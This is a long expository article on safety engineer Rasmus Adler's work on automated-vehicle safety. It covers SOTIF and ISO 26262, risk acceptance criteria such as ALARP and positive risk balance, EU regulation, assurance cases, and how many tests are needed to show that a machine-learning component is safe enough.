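# Rasmus Adler on SOTIF, acceptable residual risk and when an automated vehicle is safe enough

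## Hazards with and without a fault: ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and Adler's way of joining them

Rasmus Adler is a safety engineer at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Kaiserslautern, Germany, where he manages the programme on autonomous systems. For his doctorate he developed fail-operational designs, which keep a system working after part of it breaks, for active safety systems such as electronic stability control. These details come from the biography attached to his Fraunhofer IESE blog post *Autonomous or merely highly automated* (2019). According to Adler and Feth's *Which laws, standards, and research initiatives exist to make Artificial Intelligence* (2020), IESE sat on the review committee for UL 4600, a standard on safety cases for autonomous systems, and in a working group of the German standards body DKE on the development of such systems.

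Adler uses "safety" to mean that the risk is acceptable, not that no harm can occur. The German textbook chapter *Grundlagen und Schlüsseltechnologien für autonomes Fahren* quotes this definition from him as its motto. The two main international standards on the safety of vehicle electronics share this idea but cover hazards with different causes. ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. ISO 21448 deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These are gaps in the specification or limits of performance that can make a vehicle dangerous although nothing is broken. ISO (2022), in the first full edition of ISO 21448, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A risk is unreasonable if people judge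 it unacceptable by the moral concepts of their society, but where to draw that line is a separate problem.

### One pedestrian, two causes

A car approaches a crossing, a pedestrian steps onto the road, and the car does not brake. In one version of this accident, the camera has failed because a chip has died or a software bug has frozen the picture. ISO 26262 covers both random hardware failures and systematic failures such as bugs. Engineers identify the hazards, rate the risk, set safety goals and then add measures such as a second camera, or a monitor that detects the frozen picture and stops the car.

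In the other version, nothing is broken. The sun is low behind the pedestrian, glare washes out the camera image, and the software reports an empty road. A second camera of the same type would not help, since the same sun would blind it. itemis, a software company, makes this point about identical redundancy in its glossary entry on the standard and recommends complementary sensors, a sharper specification and validation in real operating conditions. It also warns that a purely fault-oriented analysis, which covers how each part can fail, will not reveal such hazards.

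Low sun is the triggering condition here, the circumstance in a driving scenario that turns a weakness into hazardous behaviour. The weakness itself is the functional insufficiency. ISO calls it a performance insufficiency if the camera or its software has reached a technical limit, and an insufficiency of specification if, for example, the developers never required the system to cope with low sun.

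Low sun activates the weakness in the camera system, which then delivers a wrong output. Alone or together with wrong outputs from other elements, this leads to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, in this case a failure to brake. Someone is harmed only if they are in the way and nobody gains control in time. If a radar would normally have caught the camera's omission, the accident also requires a weakness in the radar, and ISO calls this a multiple-point functional insufficiency.

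Misuse can be a triggering condition, just as the low sun can. An example is switching on a highway function in a city, where it does not react to stop signs. Falling asleep in a car that needs supervision is not a triggering condition, because it does not cause the car's error but only prevents the driver from correcting it.

The boundary between the two standards is partly a convention. ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but keeps the two apart because they need different countermeasures. In their overview of standards, Adler and Patrik Feth, then at the sensor manufacturer SICK, treat functional insufficiencies as something new, describing the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448 as addressing a "new error class".

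Low sun is only one of countless circumstances, so the SOTIF method sorts scenarios into four areas by whether developers know them and whether they are hazardous. The pedestrian in low sun is an unknown hazardous scenario until someone notices the problem. If a test drive exposes it, it becomes a known hazardous scenario. If the developers then add a suitable sensor, or have the car slow down in glare, and show that this works, the scenario becomes known and not hazardous. The fourth area contains harmless scenarios that nobody has thought of. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from an automotive standards association, describes the target as proof that the driving function behaves safely in known scenarios, together with a sufficiently low likelihood of meeting unknown unsafe ones.

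### What changes when nobody drives

The industry grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, using a scheme from the engineering association SAE. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the system also monitors the road, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, the system can drive without a human fallback, but only within its operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds and weather its makers designed it for.

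The risk rating in ISO 26262 fits this last kind of vehicle badly. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Quantitative Risk Norm* that engineers combine each hazard with each driving situation in which it could lead to an accident. The engineers rate every combination for severity (how bad the injuries could be), exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether the people involved can still avoid the accident). The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how strict the safety measures have to be.

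In a conventional car, controllability depends largely on the driver. If a fault pulls the car gently to one side, an alert driver can steer against it, and the rating reflects that. For a car without a driver, the rating can include only what pedestrians or other motorists can do to get out of the way.

Exposure also becomes harder to determine. Warg and colleagues give the example of a fault that limits braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt. This is a hazard for a human driver who expects full braking, and engineers can estimate from driving statistics how often anyone needs to brake harder. An automated system that detects the fault can leave more distance. If its developers have set it to treat braking above 3 m/s² as uncomfortable, it will rarely need to brake at 4 m/s² anyway. How often the dangerous situation arises therefore depends on the design, so an analysis that takes this frequency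 as an input risks being circular. Warg and colleagues also object that such a complex function faces a virtually infinite number of situations, and that fixed frequencies ignore how much snow or jaywalking varies with time and place.

ISO 26262 also rests on the assumption that the specified behaviour is safe. ISO states this explicitly in ISO 21448, as does BSI, the British standards body, in *Driving safety forward*, its introduction to that standard. The assumption is harmless for a brake pedal, because engineers specify that a harder push slows the car more, and the driver decides when to push. Once the system decides whether to overtake, the specification has to contain the judgement the driver used to make, and that judgement can be wrong.

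Adler also sees a difficulty in the notion of a fault itself. In his 2019 post for Fraunhofer IESE, he distinguishes automated from autonomous systems by how well people understand them. He calls a system automated if engineers have planned everything in advance and programmed the causal relationships into it, however complicated, so that they know how it will behave in a given situation. He calls it autonomous if they use AI methods to tell it only indirectly how to behave and cannot be sure what it will do. He presents this as his institute's usage and admits that many people treat the words as synonyms.

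The distinction changes what counts as a defect. Engineers can trace the behaviour of an automated system in detail and compare it with the program. No program prescribes an autonomous system's behaviour in such detail, so its defects are, in Adler's words, "decisions made by the system that turn out to be undesired or erroneous". If a neural network overlooks the pedestrian in low sun, nobody can point to a line of code that it failed to follow. Adler proposes adding conventionally programmed monitors to keep the AI-based behaviour within safe bounds.

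His post also gives a criterion based on responsibility, by which a system is autonomous if no human has to supervise it. A system can meet one criterion but not the other. For example, a Level 2 assistant built on a neural network may be hard to understand while the driver remains fully responsible for it.

### Three disciplines and six steps

*Multi-aspect Safety Engineering for Highly Automated Driving* (Feth, Adler and colleagues, 2018), a conference paper, is Adler's most detailed attempt to bring the two kinds of hazard into one process. Four of its eight authors worked at IESE and four at the Japanese company Hitachi, which had engaged the institute for a joint project. Adler and Feth had presented *Safety assurance for highly and fully automated driving* in Aachen in 2017.

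The authors argue that, besides addressing functional safety and functional insufficiencies, someone has to determine which driving behaviour is safe in which situation, even if the car's perception is perfect. They call the result a safe nominal behaviour specification and treat it as a separate discipline that comes before the other two. It comes first because nobody can judge whether a sensor's range is sufficient without knowing which situations the car must recognise, and with what confidence. The required performance must also be clear before anyone can say which component failures matter.

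Their process has six steps, which they illustrate with a Level 4 highway system from an industrial project:

1. Model the vehicle's behaviour as a state machine, a diagram of operating modes and the permitted changes between them. For the highway system this includes how it switches on and off, drops from Level 4 to Level 3 and handles emergencies.
2. Examine each mode for hazards in different situations. Passing is appropriate behind a slow vehicle when the left lane is free, and unsafe when another car is approaching there. Two of the resulting rules forbid passing in merge areas and passing with a vehicle on the adjacent left lane.
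3. Choose sensors and algorithms that can recognise these situations: satellite positioning and 3D maps for the merge areas, and radar, lidar (laser ranging) and a camera for the left lane.
4. Analyse their limits. Satellite reception suffers in tunnels, so the car cannot tell there whether it is in a merge area. The camera is weak at night, lidar in heavy rain and snow, and radar in heavy snow. Two more rules follow: no passing in tunnels, and no passing at night in heavy snow.
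5. Draw up a functional architecture that implements the specification, with every distinct piece of information that passes between functions shown separately.
6. Carry out the ISO 26262 analysis, using fault trees to find out which component failures could violate the rules, and assign safety requirements to the components.

Steps 1, 3 and 5 describe the system, and steps 2, 4 and 6 analyse what could go wrong with it. A structured safety argument connects the levels. The authors chose state machines because companies often specify vehicle motion with pictures of trajectories, which make it hard to be sure that no valid sequence is missing. They do not claim that state machines are the best notation.

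In the second step, the system may activate a mode only if its risk in the current situation is acceptable, and must leave the mode when the risk becomes unacceptable. This requires a less risky mode to change to. If even the safest available behaviour is too dangerous, the authors see a need for measures outside the vehicle, such as infrastructure or new traffic laws.

The case study shows well how a technical limit leads to a rule of conduct. One sees why a tunnel is a reason not to overtake only after learning how the car locates merge areas. But the study is weak evidence that the method works. It publishes few rules, most of which an experienced engineer would have found anyway, and the authors do not test whether their process uncovers more hazards than another would. They call the details of their solution "relatively premature" and say they have applied it only a few times.

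Completeness is the harder problem. For the second step, the authors recommend tables of environmental factors and their possible values. Warg and colleagues consider this sort of enumeration intractable unless the operational design domain is very limited. A highway without oncoming traffic or pedestrians is a favourable case. Feth goes further in his dissertation, *Dynamic Behavior Risk Assessment for Autonomous Systems* (2020). He argues that engineers cannot analyse the full behaviour of an autonomous system during development, and proposes assessing risk while the system is running.

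### The gaps of 2018 and the edition of 2022

To find the gaps in the standards, Feth and colleagues started with the causes of hazards listed in the draft of ISO/PAS 21448, the provisional specification published in 2019, and added unsafe nominal behaviour. The table compares the standards they assigned to these causes with ISO's overview in the 2022 edition.

| Cause of the hazard | Feth and colleagues, 2018 | ISO, 2022 |
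|---|---|---|
| Failure of electronics or software | ISO 26262 | ISO 26262 |
| Unintended behaviour without a fault | Draft ISO/PAS 21448 | ISO 21448 |
| Foreseeable misuse | Draft ISO/PAS 21448 | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 |
| Security attack | SAE J3061 | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Communication with infrastructure or other vehicles | ISO 20077 | ISO 21448, ISO 20077, ISO 26262, IEC 61508 |
| Vehicle surroundings | Draft ISO/PAS 21448 | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and others |
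| Unsafe nominal behaviour specification | None | No separate entry; ISO 21448 includes insufficient specification at vehicle level |

The authors complained that the draft extended only to Level 2 and that it concentrated on perception, which left engineers with no standard to help them decide which manoeuvres are safe. IESE also warned in its own account of the project, *Safety Engineering for Autonomous Driving Systems*, that the scope of SOTIF might not be enough to close the gap.

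ISO dealt with the first complaint in the 2022 edition of ISO 21448, which applies to Levels 1 to 5. It also added sections on the insufficiencies of planning algorithms and on verifying those algorithms, and a clause on the period after customers start to use the function. An unsafe rule for overtaking now falls within the standard's scope as an insufficiency of specification. One of ISO's examples of such an insufficiency is an adaptive cruise control whose incomplete specification lets the car follow too closely.

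Researchers are still working on methods for the problems that ISO 21448 brought into scope. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) analyses a trajectory planner, the part of the vehicle for which Feth, Adler and their colleagues had found no guidance. *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* adapts STPA, an established hazard analysis method. The 2018 paper had criticised STPA for looking only at deviations from an intended behaviour that engineers presume to be safe. The later article adds a behaviour specification so that engineers can trace the results to the objectives of ISO 21448.

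## What makes residual risk acceptable

Measures such as a radar that helps in low sun or a rule against overtaking in tunnels reduce an automated vehicle's risk but do not remove it. Someone must judge whether the remaining risk, called residual risk, is acceptable, using a rule called a risk acceptance criterion. In 2021 Adler and four colleagues at IESE, Michael Kläs, Lisa Jöckel, Janek Groß and Jan Reich, proposed that developers satisfy two such criteria at once. The proposal concerns safety-critical components that use machine learning, and its main example is a driverless factory transporter that must recognise whether a person is giving way to it. Their argument for the second criterion comes from road traffic.

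### Why the best available system can be too dangerous

The first criterion is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Developers keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be disproportionate to the risk it removes. Kläs, Adler and colleagues choose it because machine learning changes so quickly that a fixed list of measures would soon be out of date. It would also be hard to show that the listed measures are as effective as the established ones for conventional software. What counts as reasonably practicable changes with the technology, so developers may have to do more this year than they would have last year.

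It also depends on the application and the business case, and ALARP sets no upper limit on risk. Kläs, Adler and colleagues give the example of a state-of-the-art traffic sign recogniser that gets one stop sign in 200 wrong. If nobody can do better at reasonable cost, the recogniser satisfies ALARP, but a car that relies on it will regularly ignore other people's right of way. Safety engineers therefore apply ALARP only within a band of risk. Any risk above the band is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Kläs, Adler and colleagues conclude that developers must also show that the risk is below a fixed upper limit.

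### Three candidates for the upper limit

Under minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), a product may add only a minimal amount to the risk of dying that people already face. The authors consider this a very demanding limit, which a component based on machine learning might fail to meet in practice. They also state that most existing products follow MEM, because functional safety standards do. This is hard to check for cars because ISO 26262 does not state the acceptance criterion behind its integrity levels, as Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, including Reich, point out in *Risk Management Core* (2024).

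GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new technical system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. The authors think it hardly applies to many AI functions, because no earlier technical system did the same job.

The third candidate, positive risk balance, compares the system with the human who does the job now rather than with an earlier machine. It requires automated vehicles to cause less harm on average than human drivers, and the factory transporter to be at least as safe as one with a human operator. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace the idea to a German government ethics commission, which in 2017 made it a condition for licensing automated vehicles. Kläs, Adler and colleagues expect it to yield less demanding targets than MEM and use it in their example.

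They require that the transporter wrongly detect a signal giving it right of way in no more than one of N cases, but they do not give a value for N. They also do not explain how to derive a tolerable failure rate for a function from positive risk balance, or how to derive a tolerable error rate for the AI component from that failure rate. Even the first step is disputed. In the literature that Koopman and Widen review, one report makes the case for deploying automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than human drivers, while a survey-based study found that people would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times safer.

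### The cost curve

The authors combine the two criteria in a diagram. The horizontal axis shows effort or cost, and the vertical axis shows how likely the component is to make a dangerous error. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, because the early measures achieve most. Three points on it matter:

- At point A, the curve crosses the fixed limit.
- At point B, it has become so flat that a further measure is no longer worth its cost. Developers have reached ALARP.
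- At point C, developers can show with the required confidence that the error rate is below the limit. C lies beyond A because a test covers only a sample of all cases, so the component needs a margin.

Developers have to invest up to B or C, whichever is further along.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the criteria interact. A team starts with the recogniser that misses one stop sign in 200 and has three equally expensive measures available.

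| Measures taken | Error rate | Missed signs per 100,000 | Misses avoided by the latest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 200 | 500 | – |
| First | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 400 |
| First and second | 1 in 4,000 | 25 | 75 |
| All three | 1 in 5,000 | 20 | 5 |

If avoiding 75 misses justifies the price of a measure but avoiding five does not, a team following ALARP stops after the second measure.

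If the fixed limit is one in 500, the first measure alone meets it. The team must still take the second, because ALARP is the stricter criterion here. If the limit is one in 10,000, even all three measures leave twice as many errors as allowed. The team must not release the system as it is, even though it has done everything reasonable. It can look for a different kind of measure, restrict the car to roads whose stop signs are on a map, or give up the product.

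If the limit is one in 4,500, the team must take the third measure even though it is poor value. Kläs, Adler and colleagues ask whether anyone should pursue a product that needs more investment than is reasonably practicable, but they set the question aside because it is not directly about safety. The example also assumes the error rates are known. In practice, the team would have to reach point C, which makes each limit somewhat harder to meet.

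### What ISO and the European Commission require

ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to set acceptance criteria for every hazardous event that can injure someone and that the people involved cannot generally control, according to Putze, Westhofen and colleagues in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023). The standard names ALARP, MEM, GAMAB and positive risk balance as possible rationales for these criteria, but it does not require manufacturers to combine ALARP with a fixed limit. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) treats all four as quantitative and as needing a benchmark, which for ALARP is an assessment of whether further measures are feasible. Kläs, Adler and colleagues, by contrast, use ALARP where they have no target value to offer.

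ISO requires the residual risk to be lower than the acceptance criterion. It also requires that there be no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users.

Putze and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, criticise ISO for promoting quantitative criteria without giving a sound method for using them. None of the clauses they examined requires manufacturers to quantify risk at all. An annex does contain an example, which starts from an acceptable rate of harm and calculates how often the vehicle may behave dangerously:

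acceptable rate of harm = rate of hazardous behaviour × P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(severity)

The three probabilities are that the behaviour occurs where it can hurt someone, that nobody prevents the accident, and that the harm is of the severity in question. In an invented example, if the acceptable rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour and each probability is one in ten, the vehicle may show the behaviour once in 10,000 hours.

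Putze and colleagues find three mistakes in this calculation. Each probability should depend on all the earlier steps in the chain, but ISO's notation links it only to the step before. The formula also covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same harm. In their example, an automated car cannot properly see plates of ice on a truck's roof. It may follow too closely, or it may swerve badly when the ice falls, and either way the ice can hit it. If engineers allow each behaviour the full acceptable rate, the total can be twice what they intended. Putze and colleagues propose adding up all known chains of events, which gives an upper bound on the risk.

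Their third objection is that ISO assumes the probabilities are known from field data. But a car that is allowed to drive only in traffic jams meets a truck ahead more often than other cars do, so its exposure to that situation depends on its design. Warg and colleagues had raised the same problem for the risk rating in ISO 26262.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), manufacturers of fully automated vehicles must define acceptance criteria for evaluating the residual risk in the operational design domain. They must consider accident data where available, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art. The Commission defines an unreasonable risk as one that is higher overall than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This amounts to a weak form of positive risk balance, since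 the automated vehicle only has to be no riskier overall. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) changed the rules for automated valet parking and several definitions, but not the duty to define acceptance criteria.

A footnote in EU Regulation 2022/1426 gives an indicative value of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. For a fleet of 1,500 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day, that is about one death every two years. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) stress in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, the guidance from the Commission's research centre, that this value is only an example. Manufacturers may choose any metric, including a qualitative one, if they can show that the vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable service, such as a taxi for a robotaxi. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues also warn that accident statistics include reckless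 drivers as well as careful ones, and suggest a more ambitious threshold to compensate. They consider it good practice to tighten the criteria over time.

The Commission thus requires a comparison with human driving but lets the manufacturer set the number. It requires the state of the art to be taken into account, which is a weaker obligation than adopting every measure that is worth its cost. German law is less clear about the comparison. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) found one passage in the national regulation that implies automated vehicles should be as good as human drivers and another that requires them to be better.

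### Positive risk balance in an approved car

BMW has used positive risk balance for the Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 system that obtained approval. It drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), the account by BMW and its partners, describes how they made the criterion precise.

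They compare the system with human drivers separately for accidents with at least light injuries, accidents with at least severe injuries, and fatal accidents. In each category, the system's rate multiplied by a safety factor greater than one must be lower than the human rate. A reduction in light injuries therefore cannot compensate for additional deaths. In an example with invented statistics, human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and ten deaths in a billion hours, so the human rate for severe or fatal injuries is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. With a safety factor of two, the system's rate would have to be below 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

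To derive individual requirements from this overall criterion, the engineers look at one hazardous scenario at a time, such as a slower car cutting in. They multiply how often the scenario occurs by the probabilities that the system reacts wrongly, that a collision follows and that someone is injured. Once the scenario is assigned a share of the permitted risk, they can calculate the highest tolerable probability of a wrong reaction. Werling and colleagues developed this method because they found ISO 21448 vague about how to break down the overall criterion.

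The same calculation could supply the number that Kläs, Adler and colleagues leave open. Suppose, again with invented figures, that missed stop signs are allowed to cause at most 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour and that the car passes ten stop signs an hour. One missed sign in 1,000 leads to a collision, and one such collision in 100 is fatal. The car may then miss at most one sign in 10,000, and the recogniser in the table exceeds that limit even with all three measures. If only one missed sign in 20,000 led to a collision, the limit would be one in 500, which the recogniser meets after the first measure. In this example, whether the product is safe enough depends on an estimate of how often other drivers brake in time.

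BMW's account shows that a company can turn positive risk balance into requirements for a real product, at least for a slow system on roads without crossing traffic. It does not show how large the safety gain is, because the authors chose their example figures for clarity over realism. BMW considers its safety concept validated once the total risk meets the criterion, whereas Kläs, Adler and colleagues, in the IESE proposal, would also ask whether a further measure at reasonable cost remained.

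The choice of comparison matters as much as the arithmetic. Werling and colleagues note that restricting a system to easier conditions can make the criterion stricter, because human drivers also have fewer accidents in those conditions. Koopman and Widen report that the death rate per mile differs by a factor of about five between the safest and the most dangerous type of road in Pennsylvania. They also describe a "risk subsidy", in which a new car with automatic emergency braking may be safer than the average car on the road even if it is more dangerous with its automated driving switched on than off. Comparing the car with the whole fleet would hide that increase in risk.

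### What an average hides

Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, regard positive risk balance as necessary but insufficient. In one of their hypothetical examples, automated vehicles halve road deaths, but every person they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but all the remaining ones happen because automated vehicles roll through stop signs. Both outcomes meet the criterion of positive risk balance, but the first shifts risk onto a vulnerable group, and the second involves driving that would count as negligent in a human.

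In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman concludes that an acceptably safe vehicle has to meet several constraints, and that a good result on one cannot make up for violating another. The constraints include that the vehicle has a positive risk balance, that it exposes no identifiable group to a substantially higher risk, that it obeys traffic rules unless it has a good reason not to, and that it never does anything for which a human could lose their licence. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and Widen add that regulators may judge individual behaviours regardless of the net risk.

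The IESE proposal likewise requires both of its criteria to hold. It also answers part of the objection, because ALARP requires a cheap software change that would stop the cars from rolling through stop signs, however safe they already are on average. Koopman and Widen predict that at least some people concerned with public safety will object to systematic losses that the manufacturer might have prevented at reasonable cost, even if total harm has fallen.

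It does not protect a small group reliably, though, because ALARP weighs the cost of a measure against the total reduction in errors. Suppose a recogniser misses 200 pedestrians in a million, and 1,000 of the million use wheelchairs. It misses ten of the wheelchair users (one in 100) and 190 of the others (about one in 5,000). One measure would eliminate all ten misses among wheelchair users. Another, at the same price, would prevent 19 of the other 190. The second measure costs less per avoided error, and the first may not be worth its price. The fixed limit does not protect the wheelchair users either if it applies to the overall rate of one in 5,000.

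The proposal also fails to cover some negligent driving. Its limit on recognition errors covers every missed stop sign, including those where nobody gets hurt. But a car can recognise a stop sign perfectly and still roll past it because its developers programmed it to. That error is in the specification of the driving behaviour, which is outside the component the proposal covers.

Developers could close much of the first gap by setting a separate value of N for each group of road users or each kind of scenario. They would then apply ALARP below all of these limits. Kläs, Adler and colleagues do not propose this, but their scheme would allow it. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) similarly distinguishes "global" from "scenario-based" acceptance criteria. ISO's condition about specific road users has the same purpose, although it applies only to known scenarios. The European Commission also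 sets requirements for individual situations, and a good average cannot offset a failure to meet them. For instance, an automated vehicle travelling in town at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at walking pace.

Setting more limits means justifying more numbers. Each subdivision of the accident data leaves fewer accidents on which to base a limit, and engineers cannot calculate how much risk a wheelchair user should have to bear for the benefit of other road users. Salem and colleagues treat acceptance criteria as something for society to negotiate, and their method does not define them.

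## Arguing that a system is safe enough

Even when everyone agrees on the acceptance criteria, a developer has to convince a certifier or an authority that a particular system meets them. Adler and his colleagues propose doing this with an assurance case, a structured argument that outsiders can inspect piece by piece. Their 2021 proposal to combine ALARP with a fixed limit outlined the upper levels of such an argument.

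### Claims, reasoning steps, assumptions and evidence

Adler and Michael Kläs use an electrical product to explain the structure of a safety argument in a 2022 article for KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standardisation. The top claim is that the product is safe. A reasoning step links this claim to premises that would make it true, one of which is that the electrical hazard is under control. Each premise then becomes a claim that needs its own support. The hazard is under control if the power cable is undamaged, which requires adequate insulation. The developer keeps splitting claims until they can be supported directly with evidence, such as a test result. Many steps hold only under assumptions, such as that the user is experienced, and the developer has to write these down.

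An assumption in an assurance case can restrict how people may use the product. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Kläs, 2022) describes an infrared camera that detects workers by their warmth. Its supplier has to assume that clothing does not hide this warmth. The manufacturer of the whole machine builds its assurance case on those of its suppliers, and checks that each supplier's assumptions are guaranteed by other components. No component can guarantee anything about clothing, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what workers wear near the machine.

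### Why not a checklist?

Functional safety standards usually work more like a checklist. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, engineers determine a Safety Integrity Level (SIL) for a function and choose measures from tables for that level. Adler and Kläs see two obstacles to adding tables for machine learning. The standards do not state how effective a software measure has to be, so there is no benchmark for new ones. The target failure rates are also out of reach. At SIL 4, the strictest level, a function may fail once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Common classification models are wrong once in every 10 to 1,000 cases, even after developers apply many of the usual measures.

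A checklist also leaves out the reasons its measures should make a product safe. Those reasons may depend on safety functions being simple, like a light barrier that stops a machine. If a robot dodges people by predicting their movements, the reasons may no longer hold, and an auditor who checks every item on the list may not notice. An assurance case states the reasons so that the auditor can challenge them, which is why Adler and Kläs recommend it where experience with a technology is lacking. They admit that a checklist requires less reasoning and can be faster and cheaper.

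### Two claims and five phases

The driverless transporter in the 2021 proposal works in a factory or warehouse, not on public roads. Forklift drivers watch people's eyes and hand gestures to see whether they are giving way. A transporter needs an AI component to do this if it is to move as flexibly, and the dangerous error is wrongly classifying someone as having given way. The form of the argument also applies to cars, but a factory owner can control the surroundings far more than a carmaker can control a city.

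The top claim is that the AI component is sufficiently safe. It splits into two claims, that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable and that the component meets its quantitative target. In their later paper, Adler and Kläs put two conditions before this split. Developers should use a machine-learned model only where conventional software could hardly do the job, and they should limit the consequences of its errors, for example with plausibility checks.

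Kläs, Adler and colleagues then go through the component's life cycle to avoid relying on a list of known AI weaknesses that is probably incomplete.

| Phase | Work on the transporter | Supports "as low as reasonably practicable" | Supports "target met" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Define the task, the intended scope and the target | Yes | Yes |
| Construction | Train the model | Yes | No |
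| Analysis | Study its errors in order to improve it | Yes | No |
| Testing | Measure its error rate on unused data | No | Yes |
| Operation | Watch for uncertain situations and a change of scope | Yes | Yes |

Construction cannot show that the model meets the target, because developers are fitting the model to data and not testing it soundly. During analysis, they run the model on examples and count the errors, as in testing, but they use the results to change the model and choose between versions. A good score may therefore only mean that they have adapted the model to those examples. Testing needs data that nobody has used in either phase. Testing does not support the ALARP claim, because its purpose is to measure the model, not to improve it.

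The authors know of no sufficient threshold for most measures in construction and analysis, so they propose a stopping rule instead. For example, developers searching for better training settings would continue as long as the model still improves by a reasonable amount.

### How many tests are enough?

The authors suggest a probability of less than 0.0001 that a test wrongly confirms the target. If the transporter's true error rate is one in N or worse, it should therefore have less than one chance in 10,000 of passing. The required number of tests follows from a short calculation. Suppose the developer tests n independent and representative encounters in which the person has not given way, and the transporter makes no error. At a true error rate of 1/N, the probability of this result is (1 − 1/N)ⁿ. Setting it to 0.0001 gives:

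n = ln(0.0001) / ln(1 − 1/N) ≈ 9.2 × N

For N = 10,000, the developer needs about 92,100 encounters. If the test plan allows one error, the probability of at most one error must be as low as 0.0001, which raises the number of encounters to about 117,600. The developer must set the permitted number of errors before testing, because a developer who keeps adding encounters after a failure until the result looks good is more likely to pass an unsafe system.

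To pass reliably, the transporter must have an error rate far below the limit. If it errs once in 20,000 encounters, half the permitted rate, it has only a 1% chance of completing 92,100 encounters without an error. If it errs once in 100,000, the chance of passing is 40%, or 67% in the longer test that allows one error. This is why there is a margin between points A and C on the cost curve.

The encounters must also be independent, because a thousand video frames of the same person at the same corner count for little more than one case.

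If the test data do not represent the conditions of use, the calculation gives false confidence. Suppose all 92,100 encounters were in good light, but 5% of the transporter's real work is in dim light, where it errs once in 100 encounters. Even if it never errs in good light, its overall error rate is one in 2,000, five times the limit. Another million tests in good light would not reveal the problem. For a car, the missing condition could be low sun. Its test data have to cover the whole operational design domain, with each condition as frequent as on the road.

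Deliberately difficult tests do not meet this requirement either. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), to stop sign recognition. His verification data include extra images of extreme conditions, such as fog combined with low light and partly hidden signs. These images help to find weaknesses, but the error rate on them is not the error rate on the road. To estimate the latter, engineers would have to weight the results by how often each condition occurs.

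### Use outside the intended scope

Even a perfect test supports the target only while the system stays within the scope its developers specified. Kläs, Jöckel, Adler and Reich (2022) include this problem in the calculation in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*. Their example is a car's stop sign recogniser for public streets in Germany. It may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs without warning the rest of the car, and the test must show this with a confidence of 0.9999. The recogniser therefore has to miss fewer than 149 of 100,000 correctly labelled stop sign images, although 0.2% would be 200.

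The car might cross into France, or the German authorities might change the design of the sign. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so the authors assume the worst, which is that the recogniser always fails there:

probability of a dangerous error ≤ p(test) × (1 − p(outside)) + p(outside)

Here p(test) is the upper bound on the error rate from the test, and p(outside) is the probability that the car is outside the intended scope. If p(outside) is 0.05%, p(test) can be at most 0.15% instead of 0.2%. The estimate of p(outside) usually rests partly on expert judgement, so the result is less objective than it looks.

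Monitoring during operation makes the requirement easier to meet. In the example, a monitor catches 85 of about 200 errors, but the calculation uses a detection rate of only 30% because the sample is small. It also assumes that half of the use outside the scope happens abroad, where a GPS check detects it 99% of the time.

Wrong labels have the opposite effect. If a person has labelled a stop sign as something else, the test may count a dangerous error as a correct answer. The paper assumes that every wrong label hides such an error. The table adds the factors one at a time and shows the highest upper bound on the error rate that the test may yield at each step.

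| Factors considered | All labels correct | 0.1% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Use outside the scope | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Monitor that catches some errors | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| GPS check | 0.25% | 0.15% |

These figures are illustrative assumptions, and Kläs and colleagues left trials on real applications for later. Still, the method shows how easily small imperfections can make it impossible to show compliance in this way. If the limit were one in 10,000, a labelling error rate of one in 1,000 would be enough to do so, however good the model was. According to Kläs and colleagues, most real projects would have to invest far more than is reasonably practicable to get data good enough to ignore such errors.

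The authors give no numerical credit to more advanced detectors, which compare current inputs with the test data. Developers can measure how often such a detector raises a false alarm, but not how often it misses a case outside the scope, because they have no representative sample of such cases. The authors recommend these detectors only as a last line of defence.

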